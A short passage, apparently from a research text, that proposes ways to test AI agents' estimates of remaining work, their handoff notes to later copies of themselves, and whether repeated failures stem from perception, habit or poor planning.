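The agent's estimate of the remaining work needs a separate test. *BAGEN* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which gives an agent its token use for each completed turn and has it predict whether it can finish within its budget. If it predicts that it can, it also has to give a range for the tokens it still needs. Because the prompt supplies the past usage, a wrong answer would mainly mean that the agent misjudged the work ahead.

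Researchers could test what an agent expects to know later by asking it to write two handoff notes of equal length, one for itself and one for a developer who has never seen the project. New copies of the same model would then continue the work, each from one of the notes. If the copies did better with the developer's note, the agent had probably assumed that its later self would know more than it does. If both notes left out a rule that the copies needed, such as one about refunds, the agent had more likely failed to foresee that the rule would matter.

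Giving an agent a text description of the screen would show whether it fails because it can't see an object. To test for habit, researchers could replace forty failed attempts in the agent's history with one line that records all forty. If the agent then tried something new, the repeated entries had probably been leading it to repeat the same action. If it tried the same action again, poor planning would be the more likely explanation.
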